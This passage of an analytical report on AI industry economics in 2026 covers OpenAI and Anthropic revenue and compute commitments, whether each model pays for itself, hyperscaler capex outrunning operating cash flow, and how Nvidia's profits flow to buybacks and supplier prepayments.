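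OpenAI's growth then seems to have stalled. Its annualised revenue (its current pace of sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The September figure had already disappointed investors. OpenAI had earlier indicated $70 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

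According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by adding active subscriptions to a year of usage fees projected from recent use, so a busy or quiet month can change the total substantially. Because sales rose during the third quarter, fourth-quarter revenue would be about 25% higher than third-quarter revenue even if the annual pace stayed flat at $50 billion. But OpenAI burns more than $10 billion in cash a quarter and would need much faster growth than that to stop relying on investors.

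### What the developers have promised to buy

A **compute commitment** is a contract to buy or lease capacity in future years. Accounts of Anthropic's October filing gave totals for its commitments from $542 billion to about $800 billion. The total in the amended filing is $895.4 billion, including contracts Anthropic signed after September and leases that have not yet started. OpenAI's commitments total roughly $750 billion.

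Anthropic's contracts run much longer, so comparing totals overstates its relative exposure. About half of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total commitments | $895.4 billion | about $750 billion |
| Last year covered | 2045 | 2030 |
| Due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion | about $750 billion |
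| Current annual pace of revenue | $68 billion | $50 billion |
| Years of current revenue needed to cover payments to 2030 | 6.6 | 15 |

In the table, Anthropic's annualised revenue is four times its third-quarter revenue, while OpenAI's is the company's own annualised figure for November. Choosing a different month would change the last row somewhat, but it would not close a gap of more than two to one.

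Anthropic's nearest payments are a useful test because they require the least guessing about the distant future. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. If compute continues to cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, Anthropic will need about $120 billion of revenue over those twelve months. That requires growth of about 24% a quarter, half the rate of the summer, which looks achievable unless growth stalls as OpenAI's did. Any further short-term compute would add to the $69.8 billion.

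Even with no revenue, Anthropic's liquidity at the end of September would cover two years of payments at the $69.8 billion rate, but it would leave nothing for staff or other costs. The payments also grow, averaging about $116 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030. If they took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times the current pace.

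OpenAI has a harder target. If its $750 billion is spread evenly from late 2026 to the end of 2030, it owes about $176 billion a year. If compute took 58% of revenue, OpenAI would need average sales of about $300 billion a year, six times the November pace. It could spend a larger share of revenue on compute than Anthropic does, but even if it spent all its revenue on compute, its sales would need to more than triple.

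About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments come with a right to terminate or depend on conditions that have not yet been met. The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to get out of. Some contracts are **take-or-pay**, meaning Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which are not included in the $895.4 billion. OpenAI has not published a similar breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its $750 billion it could cancel.

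A developer in financial trouble could probably renegotiate some of its firm contracts too, because a cloud company that bankrupted its largest customer would be left with servers and no one paying the agreed price for them.

### Does each model pay for itself?

AI developers' standard reply to criticism of their losses is that each model can be profitable even while the company loses money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated this with round numbers in a 2025 interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. In his example, a developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion training a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. The first two models each earn twice what they cost to train, but the company loses $800 million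 in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025 because it is paying to train a much larger model while earning revenue from the previous one.

The argument has a simple general form. Let a model cost C dollars to develop and bring in m·C dollars after the cost of serving customers. The next model costs h·C. In the year when the developer sells the first model and trains the second, its profit is

profit = (m − h)·C

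Each model pays for itself if m is above 1, but the company makes a profit only if m is also above h. In Amodei's example, m is 2 and h is 10, so the company loses eight dollars for every dollar the older model cost. If growth in training costs slowed enough to bring h below 2, the company would make a profit with the same models.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that AI developers can fund themselves. A company with m at 2 and h at 10 has a good product but still needs outsiders to pay for most of its next model. Fenwick Compute was in the same position when it ran out of cash despite making a profit.

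*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tests the first half of the argument on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model for about four months from August 2025. It estimates that OpenAI's revenue over that time was roughly $6 billion and that running its models cost about half of this, leaving $3 billion. But OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. On these figures, m was about 0.6 before marketing and administrative costs.

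This test is rough because some of the $5 billion paid for research that was also used in later models, and GPT-5 kept earning money after its successor appeared. A longer life would raise m, but a developer can't simply decide to sell a model for longer, because rivals' releases are a large part of why models have short lives.

A similar test using Anthropic's 2026 accounts gives a better result. The accounts do not separate one model from another, so the test compares revenue in one quarter with development spending in the quarter before. Serving customers used just under a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. The next table assumes exactly a third in every quarter and treats the rest as development.

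| $ billion, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue minus serving and non-compute costs | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Development compute, previous quarter | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Development compute, same quarter | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| m (first row ÷ second row) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| h (third row ÷ second row) | 1.7 | 1.8 |

In both quarters m was well above 1, so sales more than repaid the previous quarter's development costs. Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter, when m was also above h, and a loss in the third, when m was below h. Amodei described this pattern, but his example had much larger jumps from one model to the next.

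The third-quarter result is fragile, however. The non-compute costs include the $2.0 billion donation charge, and without it m would be about 2.2, again above h. Part of the rise in development spending also came from the higher price of short-term compute, so h overstates how much more computing Anthropic did. Both corrections favour Anthropic, but its rapid growth also makes the test easier to pass. A company whose sales grow 47% in a quarter can repay last quarter's smaller bills more easily than it could if sales were flat. The result would also change if Anthropic's serving share rose, as it might if usage grew faster than research.

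OpenAI also appears to fail this test, although no breakdown of its costs is available. Its adjusted loss of $10.9 billion means that its third-quarter sales, after other costs, fell short of that quarter's development spending by that amount. Its total costs rose by only $4.1 billion from the second quarter. Even if development accounted for all of that rise, third-quarter sales fell at least $6.8 billion short of repaying the second quarter's development spending. One quarter's growth in training costs therefore can't explain losses this large. OpenAI might do better if its sales were compared with development spending from a year earlier, when it was spending less.

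One possible reason is that many of OpenAI's users pay nothing but still use compute. If so, the model-by-model argument describes Anthropic's business better than OpenAI's, because it assumes that serving customers brings in money from the start.

Amodei's argument is most reassuring if a developer could skip the next model and collect the profit on the current one. Mowshowitz, however, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which requires more research compute. On that reading, development is closer to a running cost, like the upkeep of a factory, and m has to exceed h for the company to cover its costs from its own revenue.

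### Price cuts and rivals

m depends on prices, which competition pushed down in 2026. Lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, slightly more than its operating loss. Without these cuts, the same usage would have increased revenue by about 52% instead of 47%, though the cuts presumably led to some of that usage.

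OpenAI was one source of the pressure. It won back customers in the third quarter with new models, a push into AI agents and "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said the enterprise business had doubled in the quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue. This is weak evidence that price cuts raise revenue, because OpenAI released better models at the same time.

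A price cut hurts a developer more when serving customers takes up a larger share of its revenue. If serving takes a third of Anthropic's compute bill, it costs about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. After a 20% price cut, Anthropic would then need 33% more usage to bring in the same money after serving costs. A developer that spends half its revenue on serving, as OpenAI did in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, would need 67% more. Anthropic can therefore survive a price war for longer than such a developer, if it can find the extra compute at a reasonable price. It could not count on that in the autumn, because the rent of some processors rose by almost half while token prices fell by almost half.

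Model quality has mattered at least as much as price. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower third quarter on a run of models that customers liked less, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Two months later, OpenAI's revenue was flat, which insiders attributed to the weak reception of GPT-6.2 and to customers who had stopped raising their spending, according to Landymore. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing fast and that it saw new opportunities in areas like cybersecurity. Its revenue had grown by almost half in the third quarter, so a single disappointing release seems to have been enough to halt rapid growth.

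Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own needs first when compute is scarce, and could learn about its plans from its orders.

Customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can shed capacity. Usage fees brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Usage billing has helped Anthropic so far. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. But these customers can usually cut back the next month, while Anthropic booked some of the compute to serve them on take-or-pay terms, which commit it to paying for years whether or not it uses the capacity.

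## Can the largest cloud companies fund data centres from their own cash flow?

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have to build much of the capacity that AI developers have agreed to rent, and they pay most of the cost before the rent comes in. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capex than they generated in operating cash flow, and Microsoft's surplus was too small to cover their combined shortfall.

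### A forecast from two trend lines

Epoch AI predicted this in June 2026. It took operating cash flow and cash paid for property and equipment from the five hyperscalers' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, excluding equipment acquired through leases. It then summed each measure across the five companies and fitted a constant growth rate to twelve quarters of each total.

Capex is growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, so the ratio of cash flow to capex is falling by 28% a year (1.23 ÷ 1.70 = 0.72). At these rates, capex will equal operating cash flow in six months at a company where it is now 85% of that cash flow, and in just over two years at a company where it is now half.

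The predicted crossing date for the five companies combined, around the third quarter of 2026, is fairly robust. Starting the cash-flow trend anywhere from early 2022 to the second quarter of 2023 puts the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns moves the predicted date back by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year.

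The dates for individual companies vary more. On Epoch AI's trends, Oracle had already crossed, Amazon was crossing at the time, and Alphabet would cross in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Microsoft's date is the least certain because it depends on both trends holding for another ten quarters. Epoch AI calls all of these simple extrapolations, which do not separately account for the cash that new data centres will earn.

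### The third-quarter results

Alphabet's figures below come from its earnings release, as reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's operating cash flow comes from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), and its capex and free cash flow come from *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (Xinhua, 2026). Amazon's capex comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Free cash flow for Amazon and Microsoft comes from a Chinese review of the results, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026).

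| $ billion, third quarter of 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex as share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | 179% |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121% |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |
| Microsoft | up to 63.8 | up to 45.2 | 18.6 | up to 71% |
| Oracle (year to May 2026) | – | – | negative | 174% |

Amazon's operating cash flow is calculated from the other two columns. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes leased equipment, so its cash spending was probably lower. The operating cash flow listed beside it is therefore an upper limit. Oracle's financial year ends in May. Its ratio comes from The Next Web, which also reports that the ratio was only 47% four years earlier.

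The first four companies together fell $26 billion short. Oracle would have needed a surplus of that size in a single quarter to bring the group back to zero, which is implausible because its free cash flow was already negative. Epoch AI's forecast for the group was therefore right. Over twelve months, however, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at a positive $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

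Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than Epoch AI's trend lines projected. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) noted at the time that Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026. That was three quarters before Epoch AI's date, and Meta's turned negative a year before its projected date. The main cause was faster growth in capex, although chance or timing can also affect a single quarter. Including leases, the four companies' capex was 84% higher than a year earlier, and Alphabet's was 114% higher.

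### Fines, legal charges and inventory

Part of Alphabet's shortfall was unrelated to data centres. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), an account of the company's quarterly filing, reports that Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android software. The company also put $3.2 billion into inventory. The shortfall would have been $3.9 billion without the fine, and about $0.6 billion without both items.

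Whether to remove the inventory is debatable. Google Cloud has begun selling complete TPU systems as well as renting them out, and it must buy the parts before customers pay for the systems. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet should recover this cash much sooner than money spent on a data centre, but a growing hardware business needs more inventory each year, so it isn't really a one-off cost.

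The nine-month figures are steadier than the quarterly ones. In the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capex was $132.0 billion, about the same as its operating cash flow, which was $127.1 billion, or $132.3 billion without the fine.

Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, but companies often record such charges before paying them. If Meta paid the full amount during the quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $7.8 billion without the settlement. If it paid nothing, the build-out accounts for the whole shortfall, and the settlement will reduce cash later. Meta's operating cash flow rose about 9% from a year earlier while its operating income fell 37%. This suggests that Meta had yet to pay most of the settlement, though changes in tax and depreciation could produce a similar pattern.

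Amazon had no comparable charge, but some retail sales fell outside the period because it held its Prime Day sale in the second quarter in most large countries, rather than in the third as in 2025. Its annual capex budget covers robots and satellites as well as AI, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Neither point changes the result, because Fitzgerald puts the capex of the cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), at $51.1 billion, more than the operating cash flow of the entire company.

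### What free cash flow leaves out

Suppose two cloud companies each need $10 billion of servers. One buys them, and its free cash flow falls by $10 billion that year. The other signs a five-year **finance lease**, which is close to buying in instalments, and records the servers as an asset and the future payments as a debt. The interest in each payment reduces its operating cash flow, but the rest counts as debt repayment, which the usual measure of free cash flow excludes. The second company therefore reports about $10 billion more free cash flow in the first year, although it has the same servers and will probably pay more for them in total.

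Microsoft relies on finance leases more than its rivals do, according to FactSet (2026), a financial data company. Including these leases, Microsoft's capex was $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, against operating cash flow of $35.8 billion. By this broader measure, its capex exceeded its operating cash flow, at least for one quarter, almost three years before the date on Epoch AI's trend. Amazon buys nearly everything outright, and finance leases added less than $3 billion to its third-quarter capex. Meta subtracts lease instalments when it calculates its published free cash flow, which makes that figure stricter than the usual measure.

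The $52 billion gap between Microsoft's free cash flow and Amazon's comes mainly from Amazon's much higher spending, and only partly from Microsoft's leases. If leases made up a quarter of Microsoft's $45.2 billion in spending, buying that equipment instead would have reduced its free cash flow to about $7 billion, still some $40 billion above Amazon's. Microsoft also spent about $5 billion less than planned because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which accounts for part of its surplus.

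Leases that have not yet begun are harder to see because neither the debt nor the payments have reached the accounts. FactSet puts the five companies' commitments under these leases at about $820 billion, more than their combined cash capex for the 2026 financial year. If the average lease ran for 15 years, payments would be roughly $55 billion a year once all the leases had started. Oracle is the most exposed, with commitments of almost three times its planned capex for 2027. Its leases begin between its 2027 and 2029 financial years and run for 15 to 19 years.

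Alphabet has $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not started. It also has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for things like chips, servers, electricity and video rights, about five times its operating cash flow over the past year. Some of these payments will be running costs rather than capital spending, and they stretch beyond 2031. Even so, the commitments leave Alphabet less free to cut spending than its annual guidance suggests.

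Companies can also use joint ventures to keep data-centre spending out of their capex. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors provide the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will in effect repay them through rent.

Customer prepayments can make cash flow look better too. If a customer pays $5 billion now for computing it will use over the next five years, the cloud company's free cash flow rises by $5 billion this year. In the following years, the company has to run the machines without collecting that $5 billion again. At Alphabet, deferred revenue (payments received before the service is delivered) added $2.6 billion to third-quarter cash flow, though not all of that came from AI customers.

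Prepayments and leases also make capex forecasts hard to compare. FactSet expected cash capex of more than $690 billion for the five companies in their 2026 financial years. Guidance for calendar 2026 came to nearly $800 billion, partly because it included finance leases and equipment that customers had paid for in advance.

### Spending plans and the return of free cash flow

Fitzgerald's record of the companies' guidance shows how much their plans for 2026 grew during the year.

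| Planned capex for 2026, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

Microsoft's small cut in October was due to the late deliveries. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Microsoft expected capex to exceed $50 billion in the fourth quarter, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand was still greater than supply.

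The October plans imply combined capex of $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third, but how it is divided among the companies will change. Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion to reach its target, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion. Amazon has only about $40 billion to $50 billion left in its annual plan. Its free cash flow may well turn positive for the quarter, because it also takes in a lot of cash over the holidays, but that would be weak evidence about 2027.

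None of the four companies had given a figure for 2027 capital spending by the end of October. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Spending would then grow about 37%, much more slowly than in 2026 but still faster than the 23% trend in operating cash flow. Forecasts have tended to be too low. In July, the estimates FactSet collected did not pass $900 billion until the 2028 financial year, even with Oracle included.

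According to 王, the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 for the five hyperscalers and SpaceX as a group, with a recovery only by 2029. The companies will presumably need outside capital or their cash reserves until then. Because the forecast is for the group, Microsoft's free cash flow could still stay positive throughout.

### An investment phase or overspending?

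Negative free cash flow can be a normal stage of a good investment, as it was for Fenwick Compute. On this reading, the hyperscalers are paying in 2026 for data centres that will earn cash for years, and they look short of money only because they are building so many at once. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said it might be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it waited. He added, "We can fund this plan".

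Cloud sales support this view. The order books in the table below are the value of signed contracts for services the companies have not yet delivered.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Growth in a year | Order book, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 578 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 677 (all commercial contracts) |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 568 (all of Alphabet, mainly cloud) |

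Growth was speeding up at AWS and Azure, and Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Amazon (2026) reports that operating income at AWS rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon says it installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or some 2.3 million a year, and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. These are good signs, since a company that had built too much would normally have to cut prices or leave machines idle.

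The argument that the largest cloud companies are overspending starts with capex growing faster than operating cash flow. Amazon's operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion over twelve months while its capex rose by $94.8 billion, or about $2.50 for every extra dollar of cash. Reuters figures cited by The Next Web imply that analysts expected much less from the five hyperscalers as a group, at $1.57 of extra capex for every extra dollar of cash between 2025 and 2027.

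Some of Google Cloud's growth is also weaker than it looks, because its revenue includes sales of TPU systems, which bring in money once rather than every month, as rentals do. Google's search revenue, which helps pay for its data centres, grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first. Alphabet's capex already exceeded the operating income of its search, advertising and YouTube segment by $12 billion.

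The hyperscalers' order books total about $1.8 trillion, but collecting that money depends on customers being able to pay. Anthropic and OpenAI have made compute commitments of roughly $1.6 trillion between them. Part of that goes to other suppliers, but a large share of the order books must still depend on these two companies, and OpenAI cannot yet pay its bills from revenue. The hyperscalers also have to build much of the capacity before they can collect the money. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines the company's backlog as contracted revenue that it has yet to recognise, so the figure does not subtract the cost of fulfilling the contracts.

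On the evidence to October 2026, the investment-phase reading explains cloud profits better, and the overspending reading explains why free cash flow fell so much. The two readings differ on how much cash each dollar of capex will bring in. Amazon spent $115.9 billion on capex in the year to September 2025, and over the next twelve months its operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, or 32 cents per dollar of earlier capex. The same calculation for Alphabet gives about 37 cents, or 57 cents after adding back the fine and the inventory built up in 2026.

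These returns are rough because they include growth in retail and advertising that would have happened without new data centres, and because some of the capex replaced old equipment or bought warehouses. They are still useful for judging the plans for 2027. If each dollar of capex adds 32 cents to yearly operating cash flow, the $210.7 billion that Amazon spent in the latest twelve months would raise that cash flow to about $237 billion. Amazon could then increase capex by 12% without a shortfall. A 40% increase, in line with its forecast for AWS sales, would leave it about $58 billion short.

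Alphabet has more room to increase capex. At a return of 37 cents per dollar of capex, its operating cash flow would reach about $238 billion, enough to fund 49% more capex than in the past year. But a full year of spending at the rate it plans for the fourth quarter would cost $252 billion to $292 billion. Even with decent returns, both companies will probably need capex growth to slow before their free cash flow recovers. The return per dollar should rise in 2027, as finished data centres begin to earn money, if the investment-phase reading is right. A return that stays near a third while capex keeps growing quickly would mean that spending has grown faster than the cash it generates.

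Cloud profit margins are also worth watching, because they do not yet include most of the cost of the new equipment. Alphabet charged $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, about a sixth of its capex. Roughly 65% of its infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it depreciates over six years. If Alphabet kept spending at the third-quarter rate, depreciation on that equipment alone would reach about $33 billion a quarter within six years, compared with total operating income of $40.6 billion today. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36% in the third quarter. If it stays near that level as depreciation rises, customers are paying enough to cover the cost of the equipment.

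The most useful figure would be the share of cloud revenue that comes from customers who pay out of their own earnings. Sales to banks, retailers and software firms can support years of further building, but an AI developer that spends investors' money can keep buying only while investors keep funding it. In July, Meta was reportedly planning a cloud business, which would be a useful case if it went ahead. FactSet points out that such a plan would mean that Meta had more capacity than it needed for the time being and that outside demand was strong enough to absorb the excess.

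## How much of the chip industry's profit returns as new capacity?

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent up to $207 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, and their operating cash flow fell $26 billion short of covering it. In almost the same three months, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. The two amounts are close by coincidence, but the cloud companies run short of cash partly because they pay chip prices that leave Nvidia with much more cash than it can use.

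Nvidia had operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its operating margin was 67%, up from about 60% in its previous financial year. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At Nvidia's average margin, about $40 billion of this was operating profit, equal to roughly a fifth of the four companies' capex. The true share is probably a little lower, because the hyperscaler figure likely includes sales to Oracle and other large clouds.

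Nvidia spent about $29 billion, or 25 cents per dollar of revenue, on making and delivering its products, and most of that went to its suppliers. If those suppliers keep half of it as operating profit, close to 80 cents of each dollar spent on Nvidia hardware becomes profit somewhere in the chip industry.

### Who can pay for a new factory?

Annual results show which companies could have paid for their own expansion. The years in the table ended before most of the 2026 rise in profits. TSMC's figures are converted from Taiwan dollars, and Micron's capex is net of government subsidies.

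| $ billion | Revenue | Operating margin | Operating cash flow | Capex | Dividends and buybacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (year to January 2026) | 216 | 60% | 103 | 6 | 41 |
| TSMC (2025) | 122 | 51% | 73 | 41 | 15 |
| Micron (year to August 2025) | 37 | 26% | 17.5 | 14 | 0.5 |

TSMC paid for all its factories from its own cash in 2025. It spent 56% of its operating cash flow on capex and another fifth on dividends, which left about $17 billion to add to its reserves. It could have built considerably more without borrowing.

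Micron also covered its capex, but had only about $3 billion left after dividends. Two years earlier, during a slump in memory prices, its operating cash flow covered less than a quarter of its capex. Its position has improved a great deal since the year in the table, with an operating margin of 66% by Newton's 2026 estimate. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 47 trillion won on revenue of 97 trillion won in 2025, and finished the year with more cash than debt despite heavy spending on new plants.

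Samsung does not publish a cash flow statement for its memory business alone, so outsiders can't tell whether that business pays for its own factories. Samsung's phone and display businesses may have paid for some of them, or memory profits may have paid for investment in phones and displays.

ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, needs little capital for its size because it buys many of its parts from specialist firms. In 2025 it had sales of €32.7 billion and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders, several times what it spent on its own plants.

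The companies that own the main factories have mostly had enough cash to expand, at least since memory prices recovered. Their caution about building has more to do with how long a factory takes to build and the risk that demand will fade before it opens.

### Why Nvidia's cash does not buy more wafers

Nvidia earned more operating income in its latest quarter than TSMC generated in operating cash flow in all of 2025. But Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips, and joins them to high-bandwidth memory in a process called **advanced packaging**. Nvidia relies on other companies for most of the remaining steps. Nvidia's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026) lists SPIL and Amkor for packaging, KYEC for testing, and Foxconn and Wistron for server assembly.

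If Nvidia doubled its wafer order tomorrow, TSMC could fill it only from existing production lines. Nvidia could outbid the makers of phone chips for space on those lines, which would produce more accelerators but not more wafers in total. To make more wafers, TSMC has to decide to build another factory, and it loses money if that factory is half empty in 2030.

Nvidia has chosen to influence its suppliers' decisions with contracts and advance payments. It could in theory build its own factory, but it would be starting from nothing in a business where long experience matters a great deal, and it would probably wait years for its first good chip.

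### Where Nvidia's profit goes

The $28.1 billion that Nvidia returned to shareholders was 43% of its net income for the quarter and more than two thirds of TSMC's capex for all of 2025.

Nvidia's dividend of 25 cents a share costs about $6 billion a quarter, so buybacks probably took about $22 billion. In September 2026 the board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, which left $227.3 billion to spend. The company said on its November earnings call that it plans to spend all of this by the end of its 2028 financial year, in January 2028. That would require about $45 billion a quarter, roughly double the current pace.

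Nvidia could afford this if its forecasts are right. It expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter and growth of about 75% in the following financial year, which would bring that year's revenue to around $740 billion. With gross margins a little above 70%, it would make a net profit of roughly $470 billion over those five quarters, and the buybacks would take about half.

A buyback takes money out of the self-funding loop, which lowers the reinvested share, s, in the growth formula. A shareholder who sells Nvidia stock may put the proceeds into Anthropic's shares or a data-centre bond, but that money then returns as outside capital, and the shareholder could buy something else instead.

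Buybacks do not reduce factory construction dollar for dollar. TSMC was not short of cash in 2025, so an extra $28 billion from Nvidia would not necessarily have led it to build more. The money matters more to Nvidia's customers. If Nvidia had charged its hyperscale customers about $26 billion less for the same chips, the four cloud companies' shortfall would almost have disappeared, and they would have had less need to borrow.

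Nvidia doesn't have the rest of its profit as spare cash either, because growth ties up money in inventory and in bills customers haven't yet paid. Customers now owe Nvidia $81 billion and its inventory is worth $39.7 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026). Boardroom Alpha reproduces the figures from a year earlier, which were $33.4 billion and $19.8 billion. The two increases tied up about $67 billion over the year.

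The unpaid bills have grown faster than sales and now equal about 64 days of revenue, up from 53. Insider attributes the increase to the launch of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, and to longer payment terms for reliable customers. If customers still paid within 53 days on average, they would owe about $14 billion less. Part of that $14 billion may reflect large shipments late in the quarter, but the rest is short-term credit from Nvidia to the companies buying its chips.

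### Paying suppliers in advance

Nvidia can encourage suppliers to build factories by making a **prepayment**, which means paying them cash now and deducting it from later bills. An invented example shows when this adds capacity.

A packaging firm is considering a plant that costs $1 billion. If the AI boom lasts, the plant will bring in $1.6 billion over its life, after running costs. If the boom ends, it will bring in $300 million. The firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so it expects $950 million on average and decides not to build. Its largest customer then offers a $400 million prepayment, which the firm keeps if the customer never places the orders. The plant would now bring in $700 million if the boom ends and still $1.6 billion if it lasts. The average rises to $1.15 billion, so the firm builds.

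If the firm had instead put the chance of a lasting boom at 80%, it would have expected $1.34 billion and built the plant even without the prepayment. The prepayment would then have added no capacity and would only have moved $400 million of the possible loss from the firm to the customer.

Nvidia's recent deals probably include both kinds. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) describes agreements worth nearly $3 billion, including prepayments, for Amkor to expand in Arizona and South Korea. Amkor's sales in 2025 were under $7 billion, so the money may well have changed what it builds. Nvidia is also providing several billion dollars for new SPIL packaging lines in Taiwan, which will increase the capacity reserved for Nvidia by mid-2029.

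Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, finds that Nvidia has reserved capacity not only in packaging but at nearly every stage of production. This includes **substrates**, the small layered boards that connect chips to the rest of the machine. Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, plans to increase the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, with the full increase due about a year later. Other suppliers plan to double their testing capacity between 2026 and 2027.

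Capacity "dedicated to Nvidia" can be a new production line, which adds to what the industry can produce, or a reservation on an existing line, which gives Nvidia a place that a rival, such as Google with its TPUs, might otherwise have had. The Kinsus and SPIL deals involve new capacity, but Nvidia's much larger memory contracts may not.

Nvidia's total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mainly because of long-term memory contracts. A year earlier they were $50.3 billion. Most of these commitments are promises to buy rather than advance payments, but they can have a similar effect on a supplier's decision to build. Memory makers with margins above 50% can build a factory without Nvidia's money, but they need some assurance that someone will buy its output, which these contracts provide. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first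 earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

The promise shifts a lot of risk to Nvidia. $390 billion is more than three years of purchases at the latest quarter's costs, or a little under two years if sales grow as Nvidia forecasts. If sales stalled, Nvidia could have to pay for memory it didn't need, unless it managed to renegotiate.

Higher component prices also move cash to the factory owners. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for the next financial year. On revenue of $130 billion, the lower margin means about $4 billion of extra costs in one quarter, more than the total value of the Amkor agreements. Some of that may be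 the cost of launching a new product. The memory makers and TSMC can use whatever reaches them to build factories, but they can also pay it out as dividends.

### A circular deal, step by step

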